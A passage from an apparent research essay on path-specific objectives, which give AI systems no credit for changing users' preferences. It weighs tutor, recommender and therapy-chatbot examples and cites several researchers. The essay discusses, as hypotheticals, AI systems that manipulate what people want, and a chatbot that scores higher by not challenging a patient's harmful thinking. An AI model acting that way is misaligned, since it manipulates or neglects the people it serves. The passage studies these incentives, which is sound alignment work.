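Path-specific objectives give no credit for either counsel or manipulation, so no one has to settle this dispute to use them. The argument for accepting the loss is that designers who can't rank people's preferences shouldn't reward a system for changing them, and that help can still reach people as a side effect or because they ask for it.

The first premise is persuasive for political opinions. Farquhar and colleagues would rather a recommender had no incentive to influence preferences than an incentive to promote the "right" ones. But the premise applies only to changes that designers can't rank, and they can rank some with confidence. A tutor's designers know that understanding is better than confusion, even if they have no view on whether the learner should come to love mathematics. The premise also leaves out the user, who may be able to rank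 preferences that a designer can't.

A designer who declines to reward change in users still affects how they develop. In the tutor example, withholding credit for change favours activities that suit the learner's present state, so the learner spends three sessions on quizzes. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system that structures people's choices will shape what they come to want.

These objectives still produce help as a side effect when the helpful option is also the most appealing one, as with the lively lessons, but not when the useful activity is less pleasant at first and pays off only through the change it causes. The safety argument for these objectives also assumes that the delicate state is stable, which is in tension with relying on side effects to improve it. A state could be hard to harm by accident and still easy to improve by accident. But if it resembles the puzzle box, which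 opens only under deliberate pressure, accidental improvement will be rare too.

Byrnes raises another difficulty for help as a side effect. An AI with no stake in what people end up wanting fits common intuitions about respecting them, and Byrnes sees a lot to recommend it. But Byrnes doubts that such an AI could explain anything new and counterintuitive, because a good explainer notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying until they understand. In Byrnes's view, beliefs and desires are too entangled for an AI to aim at one and ignore the other. The argument is about future AI modelled on the human brain, and Byrnes makes no claim about language models. A developer could train a language model to write explanations that expert teachers judge to be clear. The model would then gain nothing from changing any particular reader's mind, but it could still respond to confusion the reader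 had already expressed.

Asking for the help works better, because a path-specific objective gives credit for satisfying wishes the user already has. Suppose the learner asks to be taught properly and is pleased to get what they asked for, so they rate even a dull lesson 3. With the learner's state held fixed, three lessons score 9 and three quizzes score 6, so the tutor chooses the lessons.

This helps only people who know what to ask for. The patient in Carroll and colleagues' therapy example at first endorses his unhealthy thought patterns. He is unlikely to ask the chatbot to question them, and if he finds such questions unpleasant, a path-specific chatbot scores higher by not asking them.
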